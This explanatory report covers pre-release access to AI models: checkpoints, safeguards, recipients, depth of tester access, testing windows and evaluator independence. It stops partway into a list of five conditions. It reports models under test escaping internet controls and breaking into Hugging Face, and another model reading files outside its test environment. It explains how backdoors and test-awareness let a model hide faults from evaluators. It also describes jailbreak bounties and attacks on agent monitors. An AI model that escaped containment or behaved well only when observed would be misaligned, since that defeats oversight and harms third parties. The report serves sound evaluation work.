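# Who should get access to AI models before release, and under what safety conditions

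## Unreleased model versions and the people who receive them

Pre-release access means that people outside the company that developed an AI model can use it before it is generally available. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all give such access to recipients with different aims. A software company wants a product ready for launch day. A testing organisation wants to find out whether the model could help somebody build a weapon, and a government wants to find that out without relying on the developer's word. Providers of critical software want to find vulnerabilities in their own code before attackers get an equally capable model.

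Recipients also get different versions of a model. One model name can cover many saved versions, and only some of them refuse to explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen. Readers can therefore conclude little from news that a company "had early access" to a model unless they know which version it had and who else had access to that version.

### From pretraining to a finished model

A language model is a very large set of numbers, its weights, with which a computer turns a piece of text into a likely continuation. Training means adjusting those numbers. Developers do it in stages, and xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) gives the usual order: pretraining, then a mid-training phase to improve particular knowledge and skills, then post-training. (A model card, or system card, is the document in which a developer describes a new model and its tests.)

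During pretraining, the training program adjusts the model's weights so that the model gets better at predicting what comes next in an enormous quantity of text. The result is a base model. Microsoft AI (2026) writes of its own model, MAI-Thinking-1, that pretraining and mid-training provide broad predictive competence and knowledge but do "not specify how the model should behave". A base model given a question may answer it or produce more questions, since questions on the web often come in lists.

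Post-training turns a pretrained model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Safety training is the part of post-training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and otherwise behave as intended. It doesn't have to be a separate final step. Microsoft AI, for example, teaches reasoning, tool use and safety in the same phase of reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists changes meant to improve the model's alignment (how far it acts as its developer intends), starting as early as the choice of pretraining data.

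Throughout training, the developer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints (Anthropic calls them snapshots), which it can run, share or train further. Base models and helpful-only models are both checkpoints. A helpful-only model follows instructions like a finished assistant but does not refuse harmful ones. Developers make helpful-only versions, sometimes late in development, to see what a model can do when it doesn't refuse. A near-final version has had almost all of its post-training, including training to refuse harmful requests, though the developer may still change it before launch.

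Anthropic used a helpful-only variant of Claude Mythos 5.1 to test whether the model could run an online influence campaign. The released version might well have refused the task, and the test would then have measured its refusal rather than its ability. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports that the variant scored within the range the company associates with its threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test had become too easy and the targets were simulated people.

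xAI gave outside evaluators an early snapshot of Grok 4.20 to test its refusals, while the results in its model card come from the final checkpoint unless otherwise stated. Testing early makes sense if the aim is to fix faults before release. But xAI could still change the model's refusals after these tests, so readers need to know what changed before applying the evaluators' findings to the released model.

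### Safety training and safeguards

Safety training changes the weights, so whoever receives the checkpoint also gets the effects of that training. Safeguards are separate from the weights and include filters on requests and answers, account monitoring, and checks on who the user is. A developer can switch them on for one customer and off for another in an afternoon, and a thief who copied the weights would not get the safeguards.

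Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have the same weights. Anybody can use Fable, which has additional filters against dangerous work in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic relaxes those filters in Mythos and gives direct access only to vetted people and organisations. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explained that in the first such pair, released in June 2026, Fable 5 passed certain requests about cyberattacks, biology or chemistry to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. This disadvantaged some legitimate scientists, which Anthropic accepted for the sake of caution. Anthropic kept the arrangement for a new pair in November, announced in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz found no difference between the two models except their safeguards.

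Those filters are important because Fable 5, which went on general sale in June, has the same weights as Mythos 5. Anthropic judged that month that Mythos 5 without safeguards could give significant help to well-resourced attackers.

The word "safeguards" is used inconsistently. Anthropic's card for the 5.1 models describes a helpful-only version as lacking "any safeguards" and soon afterwards describes Mythos 5.1 as having none either, although elsewhere it describes Mythos's safeguards as "more permissive". Giving a tester Mythos 5.1 is very different from giving them the helpful-only version. Mythos 5.1's safety training is intact, so it still refuses malicious coding requests about as often as other recent Claude models. Anyone who reads that a tester had a model "without safeguards" should check whether it lacked only the filters or the refusals as well.

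OpenAI measures a model's safety training and the surrounding safeguards separately. It ran its main tests of harmful requests on GPT-6 Astra with the safeguards off, to check that the model's own behaviour met OpenAI's standard. It also turned them off to test jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. A good score on these tests is evidence about the safety training only.

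A model's instructions also affect how safely it behaves. Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. In Anthropic's tests on claude.ai, its own chat service, safety instructions in the system prompt (text the service supplies before the user types anything) improved the results. A company that builds a product on the same weights writes its own system prompt and may leave those instructions out. It is therefore more useful to consider the whole configuration that users encounter, which includes the checkpoint and its instructions, tools, further training and safeguards.

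### What counts as release

Release here means general availability, when anyone who accepts the terms can use a model without the developer selecting them. A model usually goes through three stages before release: research, staff use and limited preview.

During research, the developer keeps the model contained. One reason, according to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* (October 2026), is that models in development may not have finished their safety and alignment training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) treats staff use, which comes next, as a separate stage with alignment tests and close monitoring. A Japanese news report on that document, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), explains that once employees use a model for real work, it can reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code, so OpenAI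 requires a safety review first. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI added alignment tests that could block staff use, followed by a period of restricted use before more employees got the model as a coding agent.

In a limited preview, a company gives a model to selected outside users before general release. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software through Project Glasswing. It said then that it hoped to offer similarly capable models to everyone once its safeguards were strong enough, and Fable 5 followed two months later. OpenAI also previewed its GPT-5.6 models, publishing a system card for the preview and planning an updated one for general availability.

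Releases do not always follow this order. When OpenAI prepared to release Astra in September, it planned to make the model widely available but limit advanced cybersecurity work to a group of testers, then extend it to defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. A model can therefore be generally available for most purposes while still in preview for one. A partner can also release a model before its developer does. In February 2023, Microsoft opened its Bing chatbot to users on a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had not yet released. The date that matters to the public is when they can first use a model in a product, whatever the developer calls that date.

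### The recipients

Commercial partners are companies that build products on a developer's model. Some only test an unreleased version. For example, customers with early access ran their own tests on Fable 5 before launch, and Anthropic published a selection of their comments in its announcement. Others take the much larger step of giving their own customers access to the unreleased version.

External evaluators are organisations outside the developer that measure a model's capabilities, behaviour or safeguards and report what they find. One is METR, a research group that tested both Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1. Some evaluators now work on the developer's premises. Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce do so under the pilot described in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Government institutes do similar testing. The main ones are the Center for AI Standards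 and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI).

Red teams try to make a model fail so that the developer can fix the fault. They range from specialists to the crowd workers Anthropic recruits through data-work platforms for adversarial testing. Red teaming and evaluation overlap, and one firm can do both. The roles differ in who receives the results and for what purpose.

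Trusted partners are organisations that a developer selects to use a strong model before the public can, often to defend computer systems. Like commercial partners, they want to use the model rather than evaluate it, but they need capabilities that the developer plans to withhold from most people, sometimes permanently. OpenAI, for example, planned to reserve the most sensitive cyber and biological capabilities of GPT-5.6 for trusted defenders even after broad release.

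The table gives the common pattern for each. The payment and publication columns are the least certain because developers grant access to non-public material through custom contracts whose terms outsiders rarely see, as Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues noted in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026).

| Recipient | Purpose | Usual state of the checkpoint | Who is exposed to its faults | Who pays | Who may publish |
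|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial partner | Build or try out a product | Near-final, with refusals and safeguards on | The partner's staff, then its customers | The partner, under a commercial agreement | Partner and developer, as the contract allows |
| External evaluator | Measure capabilities, behaviour or safeguards | Near-final, helpful-only or both | The evaluator's staff and systems; outsiders if containment fails | Often the developer; otherwise donors | The evaluator, on terms it negotiates with the developer |
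| Government institute | Inform the state about serious risks | Near-final, often with some protections off | The institute's staff and systems; outsiders if containment fails | The taxpayer | The institute, within its agreement with the developer |
| Red team | Find faults for the developer to fix | A series of versions, from early to near-final | The testers, who may see disturbing material | The developer | Usually the developer, in its system card |
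| Trusted partner | Put the model to work, often in cyber defence | Near-final or finished, with looser safeguards | The partner's systems; third parties if access leaks | Usually the partner | The partner on its own work, the developer on the model |

### Why the conditions depend on the use

To find the most dangerous things a model can do, an evaluator needs a version without its safeguards. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) warns that the safeguards on a commercial model can hide the full extent of its abilities, producing a false negative in which the test misses a dangerous capability the model has. It recommends using helpful-only versions and disabling filters to estimate the upper limit of those abilities. Developers accept this principle. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*,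 a 2025 comparison of the companies' own rules, lists among the shared elements an intention to test in ways that do not underestimate what a model can do.

A partner's customers need the opposite. They have not agreed to test anything, and many will not know which model they are talking to.

Whether a model's dangerous answer is a finding or a harm depends on who receives it and under what conditions. Suppose a developer gives a helpful-only checkpoint to a biosecurity specialist in a laboratory, who asks it for a method of growing a dangerous pathogen and gets one. That answer is a finding, because the specialist probably knew most of it already, has signed a non-disclosure agreement and works from an account that the developer can close. If the developer put the same weights behind a public chatbot, a stranger could ask the same question and get the same answer, which would be harmful.

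Giving the specialist the chatbot's configuration also fails. The model refuses or a filter steps in, and the specialist cannot tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or the safeguards are blocking it. The chatbot also needs checks that the laboratory does not. For example, OpenAI tests how Astra treats users under 18 and how it handles conversations in which signs of self-harm emerge only over many messages. A safety condition therefore applies to a checkpoint in a given use, and calling a checkpoint "safe" or "unsafe" is incomplete without naming that use.

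Laboratory access still needs safeguards. Charnock and colleagues consider a malicious evaluator who uses a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack. They think such risks can be managed with non-disclosure agreements, temporary accounts, activity logs, and access limited to what the job requires. These conditions apply to people and premises, whereas those on the chatbot mostly apply to the model's behaviour.

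A model under test can itself escape its test environment. In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity test at OpenAI, models got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. 日本時事新聞 reports that the model mainly responsible was a research model OpenAI never planned to release. OpenAI later concluded from retrospective testing that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the incident. Testing without production safeguards therefore carries risk, and in this case it harmed a company that had no part in the test. In a milder case, an outside tester saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files outside it, which Anthropic rated as low in severity.

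When a model is dangerous enough, some safety conditions follow from the checkpoint alone, and choosing a careful recipient doesn't remove them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches the "Critical" level of dangerous capability, whether or not the company plans to deploy it. Astra was the first model OpenAI released at that level, which it reached in cybersecurity, and the company responded by encrypting its checkpoints, tightening access to them and monitoring all tool-using work. These conditions are mostly about securing the weights and monitoring what the model does. Whether it should refuse a given question still depends on who is asking and why.

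For the same reason, a test result from one use may not fully apply to another. Brundage and colleagues warn against judging a whole system from one component in isolation. They want audit findings to state the conditions under which they hold and to lapse when the system changes, which can happen within days. Some findings carry over better than others. If skilled testers with a helpful-only version could not get useful help towards a weapon, customers using the same weights behind filters are unlikely to do better, unless the product adds tools or further training that the tested version lacked. A good record of refusals carries over much less reliably, because a partner can undo it by rewriting the system prompt.

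## What access consists of: depth, information and time

When a tester finds nothing dangerous in a model, the value of that result depends on how thoroughly the tester could look. One tester may have spent three days typing questions, while another had a month, the developer's own test results and permission to retrain the model. Both could report finding no useful help towards a weapon, but the second tester's report would be much better evidence.

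Charnock and colleagues divide access into three parts: how far into the model a tester can reach, what the developer tells the tester about it, and how long the tester has. A developer can give a tester plenty of one and little of another.

### How far into the model a tester can reach

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To choose each token, the model turns the text so far into lists of numbers and passes them through many layers of calculation. Researchers call the intermediate results activations. The last layer produces a score, or logit, for every possible next token. Software converts the scores into probabilities and uses them to draw a token at random.

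With black-box access, a tester sends in prompts and sees only the outputs. This access can still be broad. Charnock and colleagues include helpful-only versions, checkpoints from different points in training, the option to switch filters off, and the raw chain of thought, which is the working a model writes before its answer. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the final checkpoint, the raw chain of thought and a "railfree" version, apparently one without the usual refusals. Anthropic gives its outside evaluators versions with harmlessness training, versions without it, or both.

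The chain of thought helps a tester distinguish a model that can't do a task from one that is refusing or holding back. But the tester can only try a tiny fraction of possible prompts, and the results depend heavily on how well the tester writes them. Backdoors are especially hard to find this way. A backdoor is a behaviour that training has tied to a trigger, such as a particular phrase, and the model seems normal to a tester who never uses that trigger. The advantage for the developer is that this kind of access reveals very little about how it built the model.

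Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals. The tester may see token probabilities, activations and the filters' outputs, and may fine-tune the model on new examples. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting its reply to a dangerous question with "Sure" instead of a refusal. A black-box tester would need to ask about a thousand times to expect to see it once, whereas a tester who sees the probabilities can read that figure after one attempt. This works well for short, specified replies but helps less with an agent that works for hours, because nobody can list all the ways it might go wrong.

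Fine-tuning tests whether safety training has removed a capability or merely hidden it. If a little extra training brings out dangerous knowledge that was not in the tester's examples, the model probably had it already. Grey-box testers can still miss behaviour that appears only when someone changes the model's activations directly. They also learn more of the developer's secrets. Token probabilities can reveal a model's size and parts of its architecture, and a list of prompts that got past the filters would help an attacker.

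White-box access lets a tester see and change everything. The tester can see gradients, which show how a small change to any number inside the model would affect its output. Gradients let the tester search for the input, or the change in activations, that most increases the chance of a harmful answer, instead of guessing at prompts. Testers can also train the model towards a goal they choose, attack the filters separately and look for internal signals associated with lying.

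Even white-box access can miss faults. Researchers can misread internal signals, and they learn little from the weights about a product's tools or a company's monitoring. White-box access can also produce false alarms, because a tester may bring out behaviour by altering activations in ways no customer could. It also exposes more of the model than any other form of access, and a tester might reconstruct parts of the model or, in the worst case, its weights. Charnock and colleagues found no case, as of January 2026, of outside evaluators trying white-box methods on a closed model.

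The best evidence on deeper testing comes from open models, whose weights anyone can download. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested models from which researchers had tried to remove dangerous knowledge. It compared five attacks that work through the prompt with six that tamper with the model's activations or weights. Fine-tuning could undo the best removal methods within 16 small updates to the weights. The success of the tampering attacks also predicted the success of prompt attacks that weren't used to make the prediction, though it tended to overestimate it.

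That is useful before a release, when testers want to know how bad the best jailbreak might be but haven't found it yet. The experiment is weaker evidence about today's strongest models, which are far larger, and it concerned hidden knowledge rather than deceptive behaviour. It also isn't independent of the taxonomy, since Stephen Casper is an author of both papers.

### What the developer tells the tester

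Charnock and colleagues sort the information a tester might receive into training data, deployment settings, the developer's own test results and its safety measures. For each, they describe minimal, substantial and comprehensive disclosure.

Information about training data helps a tester judge what the model may have learned. At the minimal level, a developer lists the topics it excluded and the dual-use topics (those with both peaceful and harmful applications) it kept. A substantial disclosure would also estimate how much dual-use material got past the filters, which would help a biosecurity tester decide where to look. A comprehensive disclosure would break down the whole dataset and let the tester search it, but it would also show a competitor much of how the model was made. As of January 2026, no leading company appeared to have gone beyond the minimal level.

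Deployment settings include the system prompt, the tools and the scaffold, which is the software that feeds a model its tasks and lets it act as an agent. A tester who has the system prompt can check whether a refusal comes from an instruction in it or from a lack of knowledge. The same weights can perform much better with a good scaffold. OpenAI gave METR a guide to setting up the scaffold of Codex, its coding agent, for the GPT-5.6 Sol tests.

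A developer's own results show a tester where the model is already known to be strong or weak. At minimum, a developer can offer a yes-or-no assurance. OpenAI once assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results, but METR had to take this on trust. Full reports and transcripts would let a tester check whether a low score reflected the model's limits or a poor test, and whether the developer had tested the model only with safeguards on. But transcripts of biological tests may contain hazardous information.

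Details of the safety measures let a tester aim at likely weak points, though an attacker would want them too. OpenAI and Anthropic have given the British and American government institutes several versions of their filters, along with documented vulnerabilities and the scores the filters assigned.

Information can matter more than hands-on testing. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on 212 benchmark scores, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic employee, and supplemented these with its own tests. This was a sensible use of limited time, because Anthropic had run far more tests than METR could, but it left METR dependent on evidence that Anthropic produced.

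What a tester learns may never reach the public. METR saw much more internal material for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose which of them depended on redacted evidence. Readers got a better-informed judgement than black-box testing would have produced, but they can't check it, and METR was unsure how to interpret much of what it saw.

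### How long the tester has

The main written standard is the safety and security chapter of the EU's code for general-purpose AI (GPAI), the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025). Developers sign it voluntarily. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that they can show compliance with the EU's AI Act by following the code or by other means. The European Commission was due to begin enforcing the underlying rules on 2 August 2026.

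Under the Code, evaluation teams should have enough time to design or adapt their tests, debug them, run them and analyse the results. The Code gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of an appropriate period for most risks and methods. Charnock and colleagues describe this in places as a requirement, but the Code's wording is softer. The same terms apply to independent outside evaluators. A developer must involve them unless the model is no riskier than one already judged safe or the developer has searched early and found nobody qualified.

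The Code also covers access after release. Signatories should give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safety measures, including the chain of thought where available. A developer may not normally delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days.

Actual access periods before release have mostly been much shorter. The figures below up to April 2026 come from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* by miclchen, who used an AI model to collect them from published reports and spot-checked the results. The two figures for September 2026 come from METR's reports on Claude Opus 5.5 (METR, 2026) and Mythos 5.1.

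| Model | Release | Tester | Reported time |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | AISI, Apollo Research | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | AISI; CAISI | 8 days; 1 week |
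| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | AISI; CAISI | 3 working days; 1 week |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio (a biosecurity group) | 8 days |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | METR | 10 business days |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | METR | 10 business days |

None of these reaches 20 business days of reported testing. GPT-5 comes closest. METR received a first checkpoint four weeks before release and gave preliminary results three weeks later. The table can't show whether windows are getting longer, because many developers publish no figure and the testers did different jobs. Red teams have sometimes had much more time. OpenAI's outside red teamers had versions of GPT-4o for about two and a half months before its launch.

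When the access period is short, an evaluator may not produce a formal assessment. Apollo Research received two checkpoints of Opus 4.6 in late January 2026, less than two weeks before release. It decided against a formal assessment because the experiments it wanted would have taken too long to develop.

More testing time doesn't help if the tester has run out of hard tasks. In June 2026, METR ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities, and concluded that it needed more hard tasks. Evaluators can build many of these before a model arrives, but they need money and staff between releases to do it.

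### The chance of missing a rare fault

Some faults appear so rarely that a tester may not see them. Suppose a fault appears in 1 of every 1,000 runs and a tester makes 100 runs a day. The chance of never seeing the fault in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*, where *p* is the chance that it appears in one run.

Suppose a fault appears in an average of one in 1,000 runs, and a tester makes 100 runs a day. After 5 days, the tester has a 0.999^500, or about 61%, chance of having missed the fault. That chance falls to about 37% after 10 days, the time METR had for Mythos 5.1, and to about 14% after 20 days. Getting it below 5% would take 30 days. A product that handled a million similar runs a day would show the fault about a thousand times daily.

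Progress here depends on the number of runs, so a tester who could make 400 a day would get as far in 5 days as the first tester does in 20. A developer can therefore make up for a short window by providing more computing power and higher usage limits. But it can't speed up the human work of designing tests and reading transcripts in the same way, which is the stronger reason for allowing 20 days.

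The calculation assumes that runs are independent, each with the same 1 in 1,000 chance of the fault. Real tests often break this assumption. If the fault depends on the task, and the tester runs 50 tasks ten times each, the 500 runs give only 50 separate chances to find it. The probability of missing it is then about 95% instead of 61%, so varying the tasks matters more than repeating them.

The problem is worse if the model recognises tests. Suppose it recognises the test in nine out of ten runs and behaves well in those. The fault then appears in only 1 of 10,000 test runs, and the chance of missing it after 20 days rises from 14% to 82%. If the model always recognises the test, the tester will never find the fault, however long testing continues. A thousand clean runs would then be no evidence about how the model behaves with customers, because a model that behaves safely only under observation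 would produce the same results as a safe one.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists this awareness of evaluation among the main limits of testing a final checkpoint shortly before release. Deeper access may help, because a tester who can see activations can look in them for signs of deliberate underperformance that black-box runs would not provide. The Code requires evaluation teams to minimise the risk of such deception but does not prescribe a method that works.

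### Three access levels and what the Code requires

Charnock and colleagues combine depth, information and time into three access levels, each of which includes everything in the level before.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Suited to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, with helpful-only versions, chain of thought and filters that can be switched off | Mostly minimal, with more detail on filters | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
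| AL2 | Adds fine-tuning, token probabilities, sampling controls and the filters' verdicts | Adds tool and sampling settings, and the methods behind internal tests | At least 20 business days | Significant jumps in capability |
| AL3 | Adds full access to internals and filters, and training towards a goal the tester chooses | Adds a breakdown of training data, full internal reports and filter thresholds | More than 20 business days | The largest jumps, or releases that depend on the result |

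Charnock and colleagues then match the levels to the Code, which requires access to be "appropriate". The Code's glossary defines appropriate measures as those suitable and necessary for their purpose, whether through best practice, the state of the art or more innovative methods. They believe AL1 corresponds to best practice, AL2 to the state of the art and AL3 to more innovative methods, which would make AL1 the least a signatory must provide.

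These levels are their interpretation and do not appear in the Code. The Code gives best practice, the state of the art and innovation as ways of doing what a risk calls for, but it does not attach a depth of access to any of them. Charnock and colleagues had to infer some of what AL1 includes. For example, they reason that if evaluators are entitled to the least restricted version after release, they should probably have it before release too. They acknowledge that the Code is open to interpretation and that they judged current practice from public information alone.

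Two parts of the mapping seem doubtful. The Code defines best practice as what developers accept as the best way to assess risk, yet AL1 includes a 20-day window that hardly any developer is known to have given. AL3 also treats full access to activations and gradients as beyond the state of the art, although the Code lists activations, gradients and logits among what evaluators should get "as appropriate". A regulator could conclude that the Code already calls for this access when a model is dangerous enough.

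The levels are still useful for describing access. METR had less time to work on Mythos 5.1 than AL1 requires, but the 212 benchmark scores went well beyond the bare assurances that AL1 requires on internal results. A single label would hide that difference, and Charnock and colleagues accept that a developer may offer different levels on different dimensions.

### Objections to giving testers more

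Leaks are the most serious objection to giving access, and the risk grows with depth. The usual remedy is to let testers work through a controlled interface, which keeps the weights on the developer's servers. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive documents to a few members of the evaluation team on the developer's premises, under a strict non-disclosure agreement.

These remedies protect better against theft of a file than against the spread of what a tester learns. An evaluator who works for several companies may carry know-how from one to another without copying anything, and a tester can still get clues about a model's design from an interface that returns token probabilities. Secure computing methods that would let testers analyse data without seeing it are not yet efficient enough for routine use on large models. Limits on how much a tester can extract also hinder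 good testing because they reduce the number of runs. The Code recommends such limits to protect weights, but elsewhere it recommends adjusting them to bring out what a model can do.

The risks of AL2 look manageable. Developers have already offered fine-tuning, sampling controls and token probabilities at various times, and Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 "clearly within reach". The case for white-box access to a closed model is less settled, although working on site would reduce the danger.

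Staff time is a smaller obstacle. The developer's staff have to build the interface, answer questions and sit for interviews. Charnock and colleagues propose a dedicated liaison and common standards, so that each evaluation doesn't require a new negotiation. Engineers would still have to set up fine-tuning for outsiders, but much of that work should carry over from one model to the next.

A four-week delay could hurt a developer more. Anthropic published its system card for Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026, and Mythos 5.2 followed ten weeks later, on 9 November. Outside testing would take up much of that interval if it began only once a model was finished, but it can begin earlier. METR (2026) had recorded its observations on Mythos 5.2 by 23 September, nearly seven weeks before they were published.

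Early testing is also the only way to catch some faults in time. Apollo Research points out that tests of a final checkpoint could not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during development. It wants companies to embed evaluators and give them employee-like access. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI's first agreements do not meet this standard.

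If testing starts early, as with xAI's Grok 4.20 snapshot, the model may change afterwards. Charnock and colleagues concede that it can change a good deal in 20 business days, and METR's observations on Mythos 5.2 also came from an early snapshot. A developer could keep the tested version available, tell evaluators what it changed afterwards and let them repeat a short set of tests on the final checkpoint. The Code already has a similar procedure for deciding whether a new model is as safe as an older one. The new model must score no higher on quick capability tests and have no known differences that would materially raise the risk. Such a check could still miss weakened refusals, which may not affect benchmark scores.

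## External evaluators and red teams: who is independent of the developer

Outsiders have little reason to trust a tester's report if the developer chose the questions, paid for the work and edited the text, even when the tester had deep access and plenty of time. Independence matters much less for a red team than for an external evaluator. A red team reports faults to the developer, which can confirm them by running the same prompts, no matter who found them or paid for the work. An external evaluator reports to people outside the developer, and often reports that it found nothing alarming. Those people can't repeat the tests, so they have to trust that the evaluator looked hard and left nothing important out.

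### The early testers of GPT-4

Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it gave early versions to more than 50 outside experts. Some of them tested whether the model could help someone acquire or use weapons of mass destruction. In *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do …*, Gaulkin (2023) interviewed one of them, Lauren Kahn, who studied AI and unintended conflict at the Council on Foreign Relations. Others specialized in chemical weapons or verifying nuclear warheads.

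Kahn spent about ten hours with GPT-4, mostly using what she called the "non-safety" version, which was probably close to today's helpful-only models. This version let her see what information the model could provide on specialised security topics rather than how well it refused. She asked how it could help with disinformation, hacking or corrupting the data that military systems use. The procedural detail of its answers seemed a little new to her compared with a search engine, but not alarming. This was an expert's impression, and nobody rigorously compared how fast people worked with and without GPT-4.

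The experts found that GPT-4 could shorten research by gathering public but hard-to-find information, and gave useful feedback on a user's plans for obtaining materials. OpenAI then trained the model on more examples of refusing requests about dangerous chemicals. The company reported that its measures had reduced harmful answers in the released version, though many risks remained.

The Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR, did something closer to evaluation when it tested whether GPT-4 could gather resources and copy itself without human help. The team never had the final version and could not fine-tune the model. OpenAI's GPT-4 system card described both as necessary for a reliable judgement, but OpenAI released the model without waiting for either.

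OpenAI also wrote the public account of the tests. Neither the company nor the testers Gaulkin contacted would describe the weapons tests in detail. Sarah Shoker, who led that part of the work at OpenAI, said she wanted to inform well-meaning readers without helping bad actors. This is a good reason to withhold dangerous details, but it meant readers had to rely on the company selling the model to tell them what the experts had found. John Burden, who studies AI evaluation at Cambridge, praised the card's unusual detail but worried that internal testing puts pressure on an organisation to hide bad results.

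### How developers engage red teams now

Besides working with specialists and crowd workers, developers offer prizes for finding faults. In May 2025, Anthropic worked with HackerOne, a company that runs such schemes, to let selected researchers attack filters Anthropic had not yet deployed. Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the filters on many different questions. Two months later, OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person whose single jailbreak made its ChatGPT agent answer ten dangerous questions about biology and chemistry. Entrants had to sign a non-disclosure agreement covering their prompts, the model's answers and anything they found.

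Paying by result suits red teaming because it rewards finding faults, but it is a poor way to measure a model's safety. If nobody earns a reward, the filters may be strong, or the best attackers may have chosen better-paid work.

A confidentiality agreement is also reasonable for a working jailbreak, because publishing it before the developer fixes it would help attackers. But the same agreement can stop a tester from telling anyone that the developer ignored the fault. This is a drawback of relying on red teams, because they report every fault to the developer, but the public learns only what the developer puts in its system card.

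Evaluators also keep information confidential. METR (2026) sorts it into six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. The difference is in what the evaluator may publish when the work ends.

In March 2026 METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and had found several new vulnerabilities. In October it reported a similar exercise at OpenAI, done with a colleague from Redwood Research, a safety research group. The developers got a list of faults to fix, as they would from any red team, but METR also published an account of each exercise.

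### What makes an evaluator independent

A developer can influence an evaluation without disputing the evaluator's answers, by choosing what the evaluator looks at. This may be the easiest kind of influence to overlook. When METR reviews one of Anthropic's risk reports, for example, it assesses an argument that Anthropic has already written. METR can still reject that argument. In May 2026, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated AI research. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that METR considered too small, too coarse and too badly framed to be much evidence about the overall risk.

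Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, thinks evaluators should do less of this kind of checking. She argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. She wants evaluators to form their own hypotheses about what could go wrong and then look for evidence. Evaluators need much more freedom for this than for reviewing a document, because they have to be able to investigate anything unexpected they find.

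An evaluator that depends on a developer's fees has a reason not to annoy the developer, even if neither side mentions it. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free tokens, which let it use their models without charge. The tokens have monetary value because the companies sell them, but they can't cover expenses such as rent. METR has received access and tokens from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Having several sources makes it less dependent on any one company, but it still needs the industry's goodwill.

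An evaluator's other business with a developer can matter more to its independence than the assessment fee. The evaluator might charge a small sum for the assessment and earn far more from a separate partnership with the same company. In financial auditing, by comparison, companies pay the auditors who examine their accounts, but US law prevents those auditors from selling many other services to the same client.

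A developer's control over an evaluator's report can range from a right to correct errors to a veto. A right to redact falls between these and lets the developer remove particular facts while the evaluator keeps its conclusions. METR's 2025 report on GPT-5 was a mild case of redaction. Sato, a METR staff member, said that METR had removed details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report, and that none of this affected METR's conclusions or tone.

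An evaluator also needs protection from retaliation. A developer can sue, stop paying or decline to invite the evaluator back. Not inviting an evaluator back is easy, and it is hard to prove that the reason was retaliation. An evaluator whose reputation depends on early access may soften a report without being asked.

### The AI Evaluator Forum's five conditions

In September 2026 the heads of several AI companies called for outside evaluators to work inside them. The AI Evaluator Forum, which promotes standards for independent evaluation, responded with an open letter on 18 September. More than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. They set five conditions:

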